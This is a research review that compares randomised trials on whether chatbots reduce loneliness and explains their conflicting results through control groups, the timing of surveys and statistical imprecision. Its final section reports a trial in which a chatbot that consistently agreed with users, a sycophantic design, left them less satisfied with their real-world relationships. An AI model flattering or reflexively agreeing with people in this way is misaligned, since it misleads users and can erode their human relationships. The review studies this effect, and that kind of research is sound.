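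Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a three-week trial with 183 people. Half talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day, and the others played word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but this is a correlation, because that perception was not randomly assigned, just as minutes of use were not in the ChatGPT trial.

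Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year students to one of three activities for two weeks: texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a first-year student they did not know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam listened, validated feelings and checked in like a caring friend. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness fell among the students with a human partner but not among those with the chatbot, although UBC News says Sam helped somewhat.

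In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li attributes the difference to a chatbot never letting you give anything back. Another, simpler possibility is that a first-year student who texts another first-year student for two weeks may have made a friend at the same university, whom she can meet for coffee.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness and sense of belonging both improved slightly more among students with the app than among the others, with a standardised coefficient of −0.03 for loneliness. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it.

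### Why the results conflict

| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Friendly and empathetic | Another person, or watching videos | One conversation | Less lonely than after videos, similar to a person |
| Li and colleagues | Acts like a caring friend | Human peer, or a daily sentence in a journal | Two weeks | No fall in loneliness, unlike with a peer |
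| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion | Word games | Three weeks | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT, by text or voice | Each other | Four weeks | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five versions, from cold to warm | Each other | Four weeks | No difference between warm and cold |
| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool | Usual behaviour | Four weeks | Lonelier and less satisfied |

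Imprecise estimates explain some of this disagreement. With about 91 people in each group, Guingrich and Graziano's trial had a margin of error of roughly 0.3 SD before adjustment for earlier scores. Its null result is compatible with a harm of the size the French trial was designed to find, and with a benefit several times as large. The same is true of any comparison between Sam and the journal.

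Differences in the control groups explain more of the variation in results. The two trials that compare chatbots with each other cannot show whether having one is good or bad, so they contradict neither the French trial nor the favourable one. The Canadian student trial compares a chatbot with a human peer, and a chatbot could do less good than a peer and still be better than an evening alone. Control groups given word games or journals spend the same few minutes on them as the chatbot group spends chatting, whereas the French control group carried on as usual and could spend some of that time with other people.

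That leaves a conflict between the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found and the harm found in France. Much of it probably comes from when the researchers asked, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an hour without improving their month. In the favourable studies, people reported on their loneliness around the time of their conversations. The French researchers asked at the end of a month about the previous two weeks.

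In the British trial, the warmer models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones did, but a month of using them made no difference to emotional or social health. The trial could therefore have supported a favourable or a sceptical headline, depending on which survey was used. Timing explains how people can feel better after a conversation without any lasting benefit, but it doesn't explain why the French participants got worse. The subject of the conversations and the order of the questions may be better explanations for that.

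Duration is hard to separate from timing, because the shortest studies also surveyed participants soonest. Changes within a single trial are more informative. In the British trial, the mood advantage of the warmer models shrank by about 0.08 points with each session, which implies that it fell from roughly 3.3 points to 1.8 over the month. The novelty had worn off by then, but some of the relief remained. Among the ChatGPT users who gave up AI, loneliness fell more in those who had held an account for longer, which might mean that effects build up over years. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ in many other ways.

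How a conversation feels depends a good deal on the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that a deliberately useless bot gave no relief, a helpful one without empathy gave a little, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat one gave the most. It is much less clear that warmth helps over weeks, since the British trial found no benefit from it.

Chatbots that consistently agree with people may do harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that either consistently agreed with them or stayed neutral. The trial of 1,364 people also included a group without AI. People who used the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions at the end, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD), though they spent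 just as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

That difference is larger than most in this literature, and because participants were randomly assigned, their reasons for using a chatbot don't explain it. But it was one of several outcomes that the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, so it needs repeating. Participants in the French trial chose their own tools, some of which may have been more agreeable than others. If agreeableness makes people less satisfied with their friends, the effect of "talking to AI" measured in France is an average across ChatGPT and its competitors as they were in February 2026, and new versions could change it.
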